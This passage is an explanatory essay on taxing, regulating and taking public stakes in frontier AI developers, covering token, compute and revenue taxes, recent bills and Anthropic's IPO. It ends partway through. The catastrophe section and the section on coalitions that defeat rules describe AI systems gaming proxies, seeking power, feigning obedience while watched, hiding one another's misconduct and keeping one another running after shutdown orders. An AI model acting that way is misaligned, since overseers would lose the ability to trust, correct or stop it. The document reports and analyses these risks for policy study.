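# Taxing and Regulating AI Companies for Public Purposes, and Whether It Lowers Catastrophic Risk

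## What it means to tax, regulate or plan for an AI company

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators, economists and campaigners have proposed taxing these companies, regulating them, giving the public a share in them, or letting a public body decide what they build. All of these proposals raise the questions of whether a government can make AI companies serve public purposes and whether governing them makes a catastrophe less likely.

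The answers can differ. The United States pays its state pensions almost entirely out of payroll taxes, and according to Legal 500's *Why AI Demands A New Tax Conversation* (2026) the trust fund behind them is on course to run out by 2032. Suppose Congress put a small charge on every sale of AI output and paid the proceeds into that fund. Pensioners would gain. The developer would charge its customers slightly more and otherwise carry on much as before, because it would owe the same amount on a carefully tested model as on a careless one. Now suppose that Congress instead forbade developers to release a model until outside testers had checked whether it could help someone make a dangerous virus. If the testers were competent and the companies obeyed, the danger would fall, and the Treasury would not receive a cent. (It would probably have to pay the testers.)

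### The companies and what they sell

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion including stock options and restricted shares, or about $1.1 trillion without them (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). The shares closed 17% higher on their first day, raising the larger figure to about $1.75 trillion (The National, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut*, 2026). In 2024 the company was worth around $20 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. OpenAI, its closest rival, is still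 privately held. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, confirmed a valuation of $1.25 trillion the same month Anthropic went public (Journal du Net, *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars*, 2026). For comparison, Apple is worth about $5.1 trillion and Microsoft $3.8 trillion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI both had large revenues but operating losses in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to about $17 billion a year later, when it had an operating loss of $567 million, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

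Because of this gap between value and profit, the amount a government could raise depends heavily on what it taxes. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, so a 1% tax on revenue would raise roughly $800 million a year. A one-time transfer of 1% of its shares would be worth about $15 billion at the offer price. A tax on profit would have raised almost nothing in a quarter like the last one. The $15 billion is the least certain of these figures because it depends on what investors expect the company to earn later, and those expectations can change. OpenAI had hoped for a value of $1.4 trillion before it settled for less.

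AI companies spend much of their money on compute, the chips and processing time used to train and run their models. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and related infrastructure between January and June 2026, according to Khaleej Times, and has committed to nearly $900 billion more with partners that include Amazon and Google. Compute is an obvious thing to tax because it sits in large buildings and uses a lot of electricity. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalogue of options for American lawmakers, lists twelve of the 34 under data centres and chips.

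The developers measure what they sell in tokens, which are small units of text, each roughly a short word or part of one, and they bill customers by the number of tokens they use. Each company defines its own token, and Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) point out in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* that the same request can come to different counts in ChatGPT and Claude.

### Four instruments

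Suppose a developer has finished training a model and must choose between selling it now and testing it for three more months. If the government doesn't intervene, the company's managers decide, and they answer to its investors.

- A tax changes the prices that the managers face. If the tax falls on sales, each month of sales earns a little less, but the managers still choose, and the tax gives them little reason to prefer the tests. For that, the amount due would have to depend on the danger. Economists call a tax corrective, or Pigouvian, when the government sets it so that a company bears the harm it causes others.
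- A regulation forbids or requires conduct. If the law says that no one may sell an untested model, the managers have no lawful choice left to make, however much money they would earn by selling early.
- Public ownership changes who profits and who votes. The decision stays inside the company, but the state or a public fund now collects part of the dividends and may have a say on the board. It might vote for the tests. It might also vote to sell now, because some of the money is its own.
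- A planning system changes who decides. A public body, rather than the company or its investors, settles what the developer builds, how much of it and for whom. The release date is then that body's choice, and so is the earlier question of whether to train the model at all.

A bill's label does not always match its effect. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's June 2026 bill as a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI firms. The bill is legally a tax, but its effect would be public ownership. Ramzanali likewise counts public ownership as one of his 34 taxes. Taxes and regulations can also be hard to tell apart. A company that can easily afford the fine for breaking a rule may treat the fine as a price, and a tax so high that nobody would pay it works as a ban.

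Owning part of a company can bring a share of its profits without an equal share of control. Anthropic has more than one class of shares, and the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund complained on the first day of the company's listing that this structure shields the founders from accountability, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. If some classes of shares carry more votes than others, a government could own half of a company, collect half of its dividends and still lose every vote.

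### Four purposes

Wamhoff and colleagues at the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, an American research group, group the possible uses of Congress's taxing power into three: distributing the gains from AI more fairly, charging for its harms, and acquiring a public stake in the companies. A public stake is better thought of as a means than as an aim, since the public would hold it for the profits or the votes. Two further aims are steering what companies build and preventing catastrophe.

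The case for sharing the gains from AI starts with governments' reliance on taxing labour. RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* estimates that taxes on labour generate about two-thirds of US federal revenue, and that AI could displace 10 to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with lawyers, analysts and software developers among the hardest hit. These workers pay a lot of tax. The top tenth of earners pay 76% of federal income tax, which is about a third of all federal revenue. RAND does not treat a loss of revenue as certain, and its size depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI firms can charge monopoly prices.

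*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an American bill for a token tax, a charge on AI output at the point of sale, that would pay for housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. In Finland, Jessi Jokelainen, a Left Alliance member of parliament, wants to tax the revenue that foreign AI companies earn there so that the welfare state can survive a fall in income from wages, according to Kansan Uutiset's *Tekoäly-yhtiöitä on voitava verottaa hyvinvointivaltion kantokyvyn turvaamiseksi, esittää Jessi Jokelainen*. A small country like Finland cannot easily plan or part-own a company in San Francisco, but it can tax the company's sales within its borders.

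Paying for harms is a different aim, even when the same tax could serve both. Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the activity that caused it. For example, data centres strain electricity grids and can raise other people's bills. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a fee on the electricity that large data centres use. Such a charge can fund compensation for the people who bear the cost, or give companies a reason to impose less of it. Either way, someone has to be able to measure the harm, and the company has to still exist when the charge is due.

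Steering concerns what companies build. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would tie the most generous tax deductions for data centres to their environmental and energy-efficient design, so that the better design costs less. Jokelainen's hope that new technology will make workers more productive instead of replacing them also concerns what gets built, but a revenue tax does little to bring this about. A planning body with the same goal could order the tools it wanted directly.

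Preventing catastrophe differs from the other three because no later payment could undo the harm. Success is also much harder to check, because nobody can count the disasters that a safety rule prevented, whereas a finance ministry knows within a year or so how much a tax has raised.

These purposes can conflict. A corrective tax that works reduces the activity it taxes and therefore its own revenue, which is a problem if pensions depend on that revenue. People who live partly on dividends from AI companies have a reason to want those companies to grow quickly, and so perhaps to dislike rules that slow them down. One policy may still serve two purposes, but its supporters have to show that it serves both, because evidence that a tax would fund pensions well is not evidence that it would improve safety.

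### Three routes to catastrophe

Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, or of people permanently losing control over their future. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) use "existential" for the worst cases, those from which humanity could not recover, including permanent dystopia as well as extinction.

The most familiar route to catastrophe is misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to do great harm. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in 2022 researchers altered a system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxic molecules instead of harmless ones. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, some known and others new. The experiment shows that a small change can make a useful system dangerous, although someone would still have to make a substance and spread it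 to use it as a weapon.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. It can happen without anyone intending harm. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways it could happen. Developers may train a system towards a measurable proxy for what they want, and the system may then pursue that proxy to extremes. Its goals may drift as its surroundings change. It may seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and it may appear obedient while it is being observed.

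In the remaining route, a few people seize power and use AI for surveillance, censorship or force until no one can remove them. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this as a kind of malicious use. It should be considered separately when discussing taxes and rules, because the people who seize power may be the ones who write or enforce the rules.

The overview by Hendrycks and colleagues also has categories for competitive races and for accidents inside organisations, both of which can make any of the three routes more likely. A developer that fears its rivals may skip a test, and a careless one may let thieves copy its model. For races, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest remedies that include safety regulation and public control of general-purpose AI, so the idea that governed companies would be safer was already circulating in 2023.

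People disagree about how likely any of this is, and the companies' own statements do little to resolve the disagreement. Anthropic told investors in its filing that its work on advanced models "could further increase the risk that our models cause harm", but companies list nearly everything that might go wrong in such documents. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called on the industry to slow down, because AI could advance faster than society's ability to manage the risks. His call is somewhat better evidence of real concern, since a slower pace would reduce his company's sales, although it would also hold back his competitors.

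A policy may help with one route to catastrophe but not another. A token tax would not deter a terrorist group, but a rule limiting who may use the most dangerous models could keep the group from using them. A planning body that controlled all the largest data centres might be very good at preventing misuse, but it would also be an attractive target for anyone who wanted to seize power.

### Coalitions that could defeat a rule

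All four instruments depend on enforcement by tax inspectors, regulators, courts or, ultimately, police. A coalition, meaning a group of people, organisations or AI systems that act together, may be able to defeat that enforcement. Two forms of coalition matter for AI.

One consists of companies and officials. A company that dislikes a rule doesn't have to defy it openly if legislators will rewrite it or a regulator won't enforce it, and the officials may get campaign money, tax revenue or useful technology in return. Igor Volsky of Tax the Greedy Billionaires, a group that campaigns for a wealth tax, told Common Dreams that "guardrails won't hold" if those they restrain can pay to tear them down. His group and the research organisation P Street put the AI industry's spending on the 2026 midterm elections at about $79 million, across 68 contests for Congress. Both groups have a cause to promote,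 and election spending shows an attempt to gain influence but doesn't prove that any law changed as a result. The industry could afford to spend much more, since $79 million is under half a per cent of what Anthropic alone took in during one quarter.

In the other form, AI systems act together against the wishes of the people who run them. This could happen even if no official took a bribe and no company wanted it. The systems might be copies of one model used by many companies, or different models that exchange messages. They might hide one another's misconduct from human inspectors, or keep one another running after an order to shut down. If a regulator used AI systems to watch other AI systems, the ones doing the watching might take part too.

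A rule binds its subject only if the subject does better by obeying it than by breaking it or overthrowing the enforcer. Company directors and officials can lose money, careers and liberty, and there is a long record of how people like them behave under regulation. A fine or a prison sentence may mean nothing to an AI system, and evidence on how AI systems behave together has to come from experiments and incidents involving them.

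## Taxes paid in money on computing, tokens, revenue and profit

When someone in Madrid types a question into Claude, a data centre in Virginia may compute the answer. The data centre uses electricity to run its chips, its owner bills Anthropic for the computing, and Anthropic bills the customer for the tokens. Anything left after Anthropic's costs is profit. A government can levy a tax at any of these points. Ramzanali groups his 34 options by who would pay: owners of data centres, importers of chips, AI companies, their business customers, employers who automate, and investors who grow rich. The company that pays a tax often passes its cost on to others, so this section first explains how that happens and then looks at each point in the chain.

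### Who bears a tax

Suppose a developer sells a service to 100 customers at $100 each, and the government charges $10 on every sale. If the developer raises its price by the full $10, which economists call full pass-through, customers pay $110 and the developer still keeps $100 per sale. If competition limits the increase to $5, customers pay $105 and the developer keeps $95. Suppose also that five customers cancel the service in either case.

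| | No tax | Full pass-through | Half pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each customer pays | $100 | $110 | $105 |
| Developer keeps per sale | $100 | $100 | $95 |
| Number of sales | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Government receives | $0 | $950 | $950 |
| Developer receives in total | $10,000 | $9,500 | $9,025 |

The government collects $950 instead of $1,000, because customers who leave pay no tax. The developer loses 5% of its receipts under full pass-through and almost 10% under half. There is also a loss that nobody collects, since five people now go without something they were willing to pay for. Economists call it deadweight loss. The textbook estimate is half the tax multiplied by the number of lost sales, or $25 here. It would be larger if the developer's price were far above the cost of serving one more customer. (In practice a $10 rise would drive away more customers than a $5 rise, so the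 equal fall in sales is a simplification.)

How much of a tax the developer can pass on to customers depends on how strongly supply and demand respond to price. In a competitive market, the customers' share of a small tax is S/(S + D), where S and D are the percentages by which supply and demand change when the price changes by 1%. If the two are equal, each side bears half. If customers can switch to an untaxed tool, D is large and the developer bears most of the tax. If every developer owes the same tax and businesses can no longer manage without AI, D is small and customers bear most of it. In *Position*, an academic paper arguing for token taxes, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) list pass-through among the questions economists still have to study, and worry that higher prices could shut out users who can barely afford AI now.

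### Electricity, buildings and chips

Senator Warren's fee on data centres would be an excise, a tax on one particular product. Warren says "the bigger the data center, the more they pay" but gives no rate, according to Jacobs in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, reports that a similar bill from Representative Andrea Salinas would charge data centres of more than one megawatt one cent per kilowatt-hour, and that she expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. A data centre that drew a full gigawatt all year would owe about $88 million. That is small beside what a large developer spends on computing, so the charge would probably add little to the price of an AI answer.

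The data centre's operator pays the tax and recovers what it can from the companies that rent its machines. Electricity is about the easiest thing in the chain to measure, because meters already record it. But meter readings don't separate AI from other computing, such as a bank's payment system, so everyone whose work runs in a large data centre would help to pay. An operator could avoid the tax by splitting a site into units below the threshold, by generating its own power if the law counted only purchases from the grid, or by building in another country.

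Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, has proposed an excise tax on data centres, including those in space (Washington Examiner, *Top Democrat proposes excise tax on data centers, including in space*). Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026) describes it as a gross receipts tax, which applies to all of a business's sales with no deduction for costs. Becker's *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers* (2026) puts the rate in the low single digits.

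A tax on receipts is simple when there is a bill. Amazon bills Anthropic for computing, but when Google runs its Gemini models in its own data centres there is no bill, and the tax office would have to estimate what the computing was worth. Taxing only actual bills would favour companies that own their data centres. Suppose the computing behind a $100 service costs $60 and every sale is taxed at 3%. A developer that rents its computing would generate $4.80 in tax, $1.80 on the rental and $3 on the service, while one that owns its data centre would generate only $3. This is the double-taxation objection to gross receipts taxes, and it applies whenever a government taxes both computing and the AI that computing produces. A value-added tax avoids the problem by letting each business subtract the tax its suppliers have already paid.

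Wyden would also withdraw existing tax breaks. In a white paper, his staff on the Senate Finance Committee (2026) propose to exclude new data centres from "100% bonus depreciation", which lets a company deduct the full price of equipment from its taxable profit in the year of purchase. At the 21% federal rate, buying $100 million of chips saves a profitable company $21 million in tax that year. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save it $4.2 million a year. The total is the same, but money is worth more when it comes sooner, and this matters most to companies that buy a lot of equipment, as the main builders of data centres do. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks of all kinds in 2025.

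Opponents say that data centres would go elsewhere. Leddy reports that analysts at the Tax Foundation, a research group that wants the tax code to treat industries alike, say Wyden's plan and a similar one from Senator Warner could push investment abroad because they don't tax foreign data centres. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute fears that blocking data centres would also push investment abroad. But he would still abolish the subsidies, because he thinks American demand is strong enough for companies to build without them. If he is right, ending the tax breaks would move few data centres. A new tax is more likely to move them, and how many would depend on the size of the tax compared with differences in the cost of power, land and permits.

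Chips are also easy to count, since a small number of manufacturers make the advanced ones and many cross a border to reach a data centre. The importer or the owner of the data centre would pay the tax. A company could escape an import tax by installing the chips in an untaxed country and using them over the internet. A tax on chips, or on the calculations they perform, would also fall on training and research, so a young developer would owe money before it had sold anything. The objection that a tax would slow innovation is therefore stronger here than against a tax on sales, which a company owes only once it has customers.

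### Collecting a token tax

Irwin and colleagues propose collecting the tax at the point of sale as a percentage of the developer's bill. At 10%, a developer that bills $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to developers with revenue above a threshold, which would spare small firms. It would also apply only to final consumption, so a business that bought a chatbot to serve its customers would owe nothing.

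The exemption for businesses follows a common rule in tax economics, which is to tax what people consume but not what companies use to produce it. Irwin and colleagues also want the tax system to treat AI labour like human labour, so that employers have no tax reason to prefer AI. The exemption fits poorly with this aim, because an employer that replaces its call centre with software is buying a business input and would pay no token tax.

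The tax office also has to find out how much a developer has sold. Usually the developer alone can see how many tokens a model generated, and Irwin and colleagues describe several ways to exploit this. The developer could divide the same text into fewer tokens when it reports to the government. It could run a different model from the one it names. It could leave out the reasoning tokens that a model produces on the way to its answer, which outsiders don't see. Irwin and colleagues would give the job of checking to the cloud company whose computers the developer uses, in three stages:

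1. The cloud company compares the developer's token counts with its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If the comparison fails, the tax office charges for a typical number of tokens for that kind of model and language. If the norm is 1,000 tokens an answer and the developer reports 600, it pays for 1,000.
3. If the norm fails too, the developer must show outside auditors how the model generates its answers.

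The norm would deter under-reporting, but a developer that really had made its model more concise would pay tax on 400 tokens it never sold. Irwin and colleagues rate the token tax as highly auditable, but they acknowledge that the technical problems in the first two stages are unsolved. For now an auditor would have to go straight to the third stage, which companies are likely to resist because it exposes trade secrets. The choice of auditor also creates conflicts of interest. Amazon and Google would be auditing Anthropic, one of their best customers for computing, and Google would also be auditing its own sales of Gemini.

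Much of this apparatus may be unnecessary for a tax on what customers are billed. If a developer reported less to the government than it charged, an ordinary tax inspector could find the discrepancy by checking customers' invoices. Token counts matter more when there is no invoice, such as when a company downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines. Irwin and colleagues regard this as a core weakness and suggest an international register of advanced chips. Under their exemption, though, many of these companies would owe nothing anyway.

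The revenue would go to the country where the customer uses the AI. Argentina would tax tokens billed to someone there, even if the developer were in California and its servers in a tax haven. This is a good answer to much of the relocation objection, because moving the servers would not change the tax owed. A multinational could still buy its AI through a subsidiary in a country without the tax and share it with its other offices, so the law would need to define where a company uses a token.

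Irwin and colleagues accept that high taxes can drive away inventors and innovative companies. They propose exempting small firms and phasing the tax in once AI profits become very large. They give much the same answer to the objection that a tax would slow the spread of cheap AI through the economy. That objection is based on the Jevons paradox, the observation that cheaper steam power led people to burn more coal. A delayed tax would do little to hinder early use, but it would also raise no money for people who lost their jobs early.

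They still want legislators to act in advance. They argue that in some oil states the government earns so much from oil that it has little reason to look after its citizens, and that a government that no longer depended on workers' taxes might behave the same way. A token tax does not obviously solve this problem, since the government would then depend on revenue from AI.

Powerful countries might also object. When European governments taxed the sales of digital companies, many of them American, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together, as the European Union did with its privacy law, because a large market is harder to threaten. They also argue that any bureaucracy this required would cost far less than the loss of tax revenue from AI, but they don't estimate either amount.

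### A charge per token or a share of the price

If a million tokens cost $10, a 10% tax and a fixed charge of $1 per million tokens raise the same amount. If better chips and competition then cut the price to $1, the percentage tax falls to 10 cents, but the fixed charge stays at $1 and doubles what the customer pays.

If customers respond to the lower price by using ten times as many tokens, their total spending and the revenue from the percentage tax stay the same. The fixed charge would raise ten times as much if use grew by that amount, but many customers would not buy at the doubled price. Revenue from a percentage tax therefore depends on how much people spend on AI, while revenue from a fixed charge depends on how much they use, and the charge becomes larger relative to the price as AI gets cheaper.

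A tax per token can sound small but far exceed the price of the tokens. In his campaign for governor of California, Tom Steyer proposed a token tax of "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data processed", according to Common Dreams' *California Gov. Hopeful Steyer Proposes Fund to Guarantee Jobs for Workers*. If the unit is one token, a hundredth of a cent comes to $100 per million tokens, ten times the price in the example. A fixed charge also gives developers a reason to redefine the token, because doubling the text each token covers would halve the tax.

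The same distinction weakens one of Irwin and colleagues' arguments for taxing tokens rather than computing. They argue that if a developer learned to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the calculations, a tax on calculations would fall by half even though the text was just as useful, while a token tax would stay the same. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but they propose taxing a percentage of the bill. If competition forced the developer to pass its savings on to customers, the bill and the tax would both shrink.

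### Casar's bill and Amodei's levy

U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced on 6 August, would tax large AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever was higher, while unemployment was 5% or lower. Above that level, both rates would rise with unemployment. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a bill-tracking service, adds that the bill uses U-4, an unemployment measure that includes people who have given up looking for work, and that the tax would start a year after the bill became law.

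In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar said that taxing the higher of the two would stop companies from gaming the definition of a token. The revenue tax would be higher for most sales. On $100 of revenue, a company would owe $3 in revenue tax, and the token tax would exceed that only if the company's tokens were worth more than $150. This could happen if the company gave a lot of AI away. PRIA says the bill values tokens at their fair market price and counts all those a company processes. On that reading, the token tax would apply to free chatbots and to AI that a company bundled into another product to make its AI revenue look small.

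The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) explains that open models would be treated separately, with the tax falling on a company that uses one to reduce its workforce costs. Inspectors might be able to identify a company that dismissed 500 people and installed a model the next week, but they would have more trouble identifying a new company that used a model instead of ever hiring those 500 people.

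The money would go to a Work Protection Administration, which would make grants to states, cities, charities, unions and others to create jobs. PRIA's conditions include at least 30 hours of work a week, health cover and paid family leave. Anthropic would owe about $2.4 billion a year at its late-October revenue. If a job with those benefits cost $80,000 a year, the money would pay for 30,000 jobs. One percentage point of American unemployment is about 1.7 million people, and jobs for all of them would cost about $136 billion a year. The tax rates and AI companies' revenue would both have to rise far above current levels before the programme could deal with mass unemployment.

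Mass unemployment has not arrived, and according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, economists have yet to see AI displace workers on a large scale. The bill's trigger does not require AI to be the cause of unemployment, so the tax on AI would also rise if a banking crisis put people out of work.

Many economists would prefer to tax corporate profits, because a tax on something businesses use changes how they work. Suppose a company can do a job with $100 of AI or use an alternative that costs $105. A $10 tax raises the cost of the AI to $110, so the company chooses the alternative. The economy wastes $5 and the government collects nothing. Casar replied in the same interview that a tax on AI ties the money to the problem, because the revenue grows as AI use grows, while a company's profits may have nothing to do with AI. His office also presents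 the bill as a way to save jobs, so he might consider the extra $5 worth spending if the alternative is to employ a person.

Osmonbekov reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a simpler federal tax of 3% on revenue from model use, which he called a "reasonable solution to the problem" although it was against his economic interest. It would cost Anthropic roughly as much as Casar's bill at its starting rates. A revenue tax has the practical advantages that listed companies already publish audited revenue and that a company cannot escape it by making a loss. On Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, the tax would have come to about $510 million. If Anthropic had passed none of that on to customers, its operating loss would almost have doubled.

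Amodei is therefore supporting a tax that would cost his company money, but a company can more easily pass on a tax that its rivals also pay, and he may expect a worse one if the industry refuses. In January he wrote that billionaires who don't support a good tax will "get a bad version designed by a mob", according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call that taxing AI would slow it down and send it elsewhere, perhaps to China. A tax on American sales gives a company little reason to move, since it would owe the same from abroad. The tax could still slow development, because a developer that cannot pass it on has less money for research.

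### Profit and windfalls

In theory, a tax on pure profit does less damage than a tax on computing or sales. If the government takes 21% of a company's profit, the price that earned the company the most before the tax still earns it the most afterwards, so it has no reason to raise its price. In that simple case, the shareholders bear the tax.

Profit is harder to measure than revenue and easier to move. A developer's most valuable property is its software and model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The developer can transfer the rights to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and then pay the subsidiary to use them, which moves profit abroad. Ramzanali cites estimates by the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy that Meta paid an effective federal tax rate of 3.6% and Microsoft 2.4%, although write-offs for equipment can also produce low rates. Anthropic and OpenAI currently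 have no profits to move.

A windfall-profit tax applies a higher rate to profit above some normal level. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would tax excess profits at 50%, along with a charge on AI use and a 5% tax on digital advertising, according to CBS News. Suppose the law defined normal profit as 10% of the money a company had invested. A developer that had invested $100 billion and earned $30 billion would have $20 billion of excess profit and pay $10 billion in tax. But a developer may lose money for ten years in the hope of a few very profitable ones. If each year were taxed separately, the government would take half of the excess profit in good years and refund none of the losses, which would discourage investors from backing risky companies. Letting companies subtract past losses from later profits would solve this problem, but the government would then wait years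 for its money.

Much of the wealth from AI never appears as company profit. Anthropic's owners became far richer while the company was still losing money. American law taxes a rise in the value of shares only when the owner sells them. Leddy notes that Wamhoff and colleagues would tax these gains as they build up or when the shares pass to heirs. Investors would owe the tax wherever the company kept its servers, and the law could tax people who gained from AI without having to define AI. Taxing gains as they build up requires a current value for the shares, which is easy to find for listed companies but until recently was not publicly available for Anthropic.

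### What to tax as wages shrink

Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, two economists whose framework Irwin and colleagues adopt, start from how much a government can raise from labour at all. If α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when the tax on it rises, the most that labour taxes can raise as a share of GDP is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

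If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 0.6/1.3, or about 46% of GDP, when capital receives 40% of income. When capital receives 80%, the ceiling falls to 0.2/1.1, or about 18%. As α approaches 1, the ceiling approaches zero however high the tax rate, so higher taxes on the remaining workers could not replace the lost revenue indefinitely. Actual governments raise less than these ceilings.

Korinek and Lockwood distinguish two stages. In the earlier stage, wages shrink but people still consume most of what the economy produces, so the government should rely mainly on taxing consumption. A consumption tax reaches spending from share income as well as from wages. It also leaves companies free to invest, because they owe nothing until somebody buys the result. In the later stage, AI systems produce the economy's goods and also use most of its resources. Human consumption is then too small to tax, and the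 government has to decide how much to take from AI capital itself. Irwin and colleagues consider the later stage an extreme scenario and plan only for the earlier one.

The argument is stronger for a general consumption tax than for a tax on tokens. If AI lowers the price of films, legal advice and bookkeeping, a value-added tax collects revenue on all of them, however much AI went into each. Its main drawback is that poor people spend most of their income, so they pay a larger share of it in consumption taxes than richer people do, unless the government gives some of the money back.

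RAND would first address the tax system's existing bias against hiring. In *Preserving Jobs and Tax Revenue in the Age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Carter Price points out that employers pay payroll tax on every worker, while the law lets them write off expensive equipment early. The employer's payroll tax is 7.65% of most wages, so a company choosing between a $60,000 employee and $60,000 of software would pay $4,590 more in tax for the employee. Taxing the software at 7.65% or abolishing the employer's payroll tax would remove the difference.

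Price prefers to abolish it. He would replace the money with a flat tax on business revenue and a tax that rises with a company's profit per worker, and would also close many small tax breaks. In his example, a company with 100 employees makes a profit of $1 million, or $10,000 per worker. If it brings in AI and keeps only ten people, the same profit comes to $100,000 per worker and is taxed at a higher rate. A company would still automate if it saved enough by doing so. It could also avoid the tax by merging with a business that employed many people at low profit, which would reduce its average profit per worker without saving any jobs.

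Fixing the bias makes sense even if AI displaces few workers. RAND's *Tax Policy Options to Promote Employment and Mitigate Federal Revenue Impacts* (2026) recommends broad reforms aimed at outcomes instead of particular technologies. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution similarly told Leddy's readers that a special tax on AI would slow its adoption without raising enough to solve the government's debt problem, and that lawmakers should reconsider how they tax capital as a whole.

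### Taxing the AI system itself

Some proposals tax machines as if they were workers. Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* describes a plan by Xavier Oberson, a law professor in Geneva, to tax employers on an imaginary salary for each robot. He took the idea from Switzerland, where homeowners pay tax on the rent they would owe if they didn't own their homes. A home's rent can be estimated from known rents nearby, but it is much harder to set a salary for a program that does a tenth of the work of 50 people.

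Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax professor at the University of Michigan, proposes a corrective tax that the AI system itself would pay. Corporations are already legal persons for some purposes, and he told Michigan Law that an AI agent could become one for the limited purpose of holding a bank account. Its owner would instruct it to maximise the money in the account by all lawful means. The government or an independent body would score the agent on the harm it caused, and the score would set its tax rate. If an agent earned $100,000 and owed 10% with a good score or 40% with a bad one, harmful behaviour would cost it $30,000. Avi-Yonah expects the agent to avoid harm so that it can keep more of its money.

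Avi-Yonah would tax the agent because large companies are good at avoiding corporate tax, through lobbying and by moving profits overseas. But the money in the agent's account would otherwise go to its owner, so the owner would still bear much of the tax and want to avoid it. The owner could keep the agent's earnings low by charging it heavily for computing. The owner could also close an agent with a bad score and open a copy with a clean record, unless the law treated all copies of a model as one taxpayer. Avi-Yonah's own main worry is who would set the scores. He thinks the job would give the tax authority too much power, and would prefer an outside agency.

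## Taxes paid in shares and public wealth funds

An equity tax is a tax that a company pays by issuing its own shares to the government, which can then collect dividends, vote the shares or sell them. A company can always issue shares, even when it has no profit to tax or may struggle to pay other taxes because it is short of cash. Most proposals would put the shares in a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns are paid to citizens as dividends or spent on public services.

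### Why take shares instead of cash

*Sharing the Algorithm*, by the American law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, makes the most detailed case for having AI companies pay tax in shares. They point out that technology companies often lose money for years while they take over a market, as Amazon and Uber did, and pay income tax only after they dominate it. A government that took shares at the start would own something valuable throughout those years, and its shares would gain value if the company succeeded.

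A tax paid in shares also avoids having to value the company, because a 5% tax takes 5% of the shares whether the company is worth $1 billion or $1 trillion. The tax is harder to escape by moving profit abroad, because whoever owns 5% of the parent company also owns 5% of what its foreign subsidiaries earn.

Avi-Yonah's *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* cites the economist Dean Baker's argument that the ordinary corporate tax already resembles a partnership. The government takes 21% of a company's profit and shares in its losses by letting the company deduct them from later profits, but it has no vote in how the company is run. Bearer-Friend and Polcz want the government to have a vote too, so that the public has a say before the board makes a harmful decision, instead of penalizing the company afterwards.

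They also see the shares as compensation, because developers trained their models on other people's writing, pictures and conversations, often without permission. In a small precedent, the facial-recognition company Clearview AI settled a lawsuit over the faces it had collected by giving the people who sued a 23% stake. Compensation is a reason for the public to receive something, but legislators can't use it to decide whether the right amount is 2% or 50%.

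Bearer-Friend and Polcz don't name a rate, but they don't envision the government taking a controlling stake, so they would levy the tax only once. If a company handed over a 5% stake every year, the government would own more than half of it after 14 years.

### Who would pay under the Sanders bill

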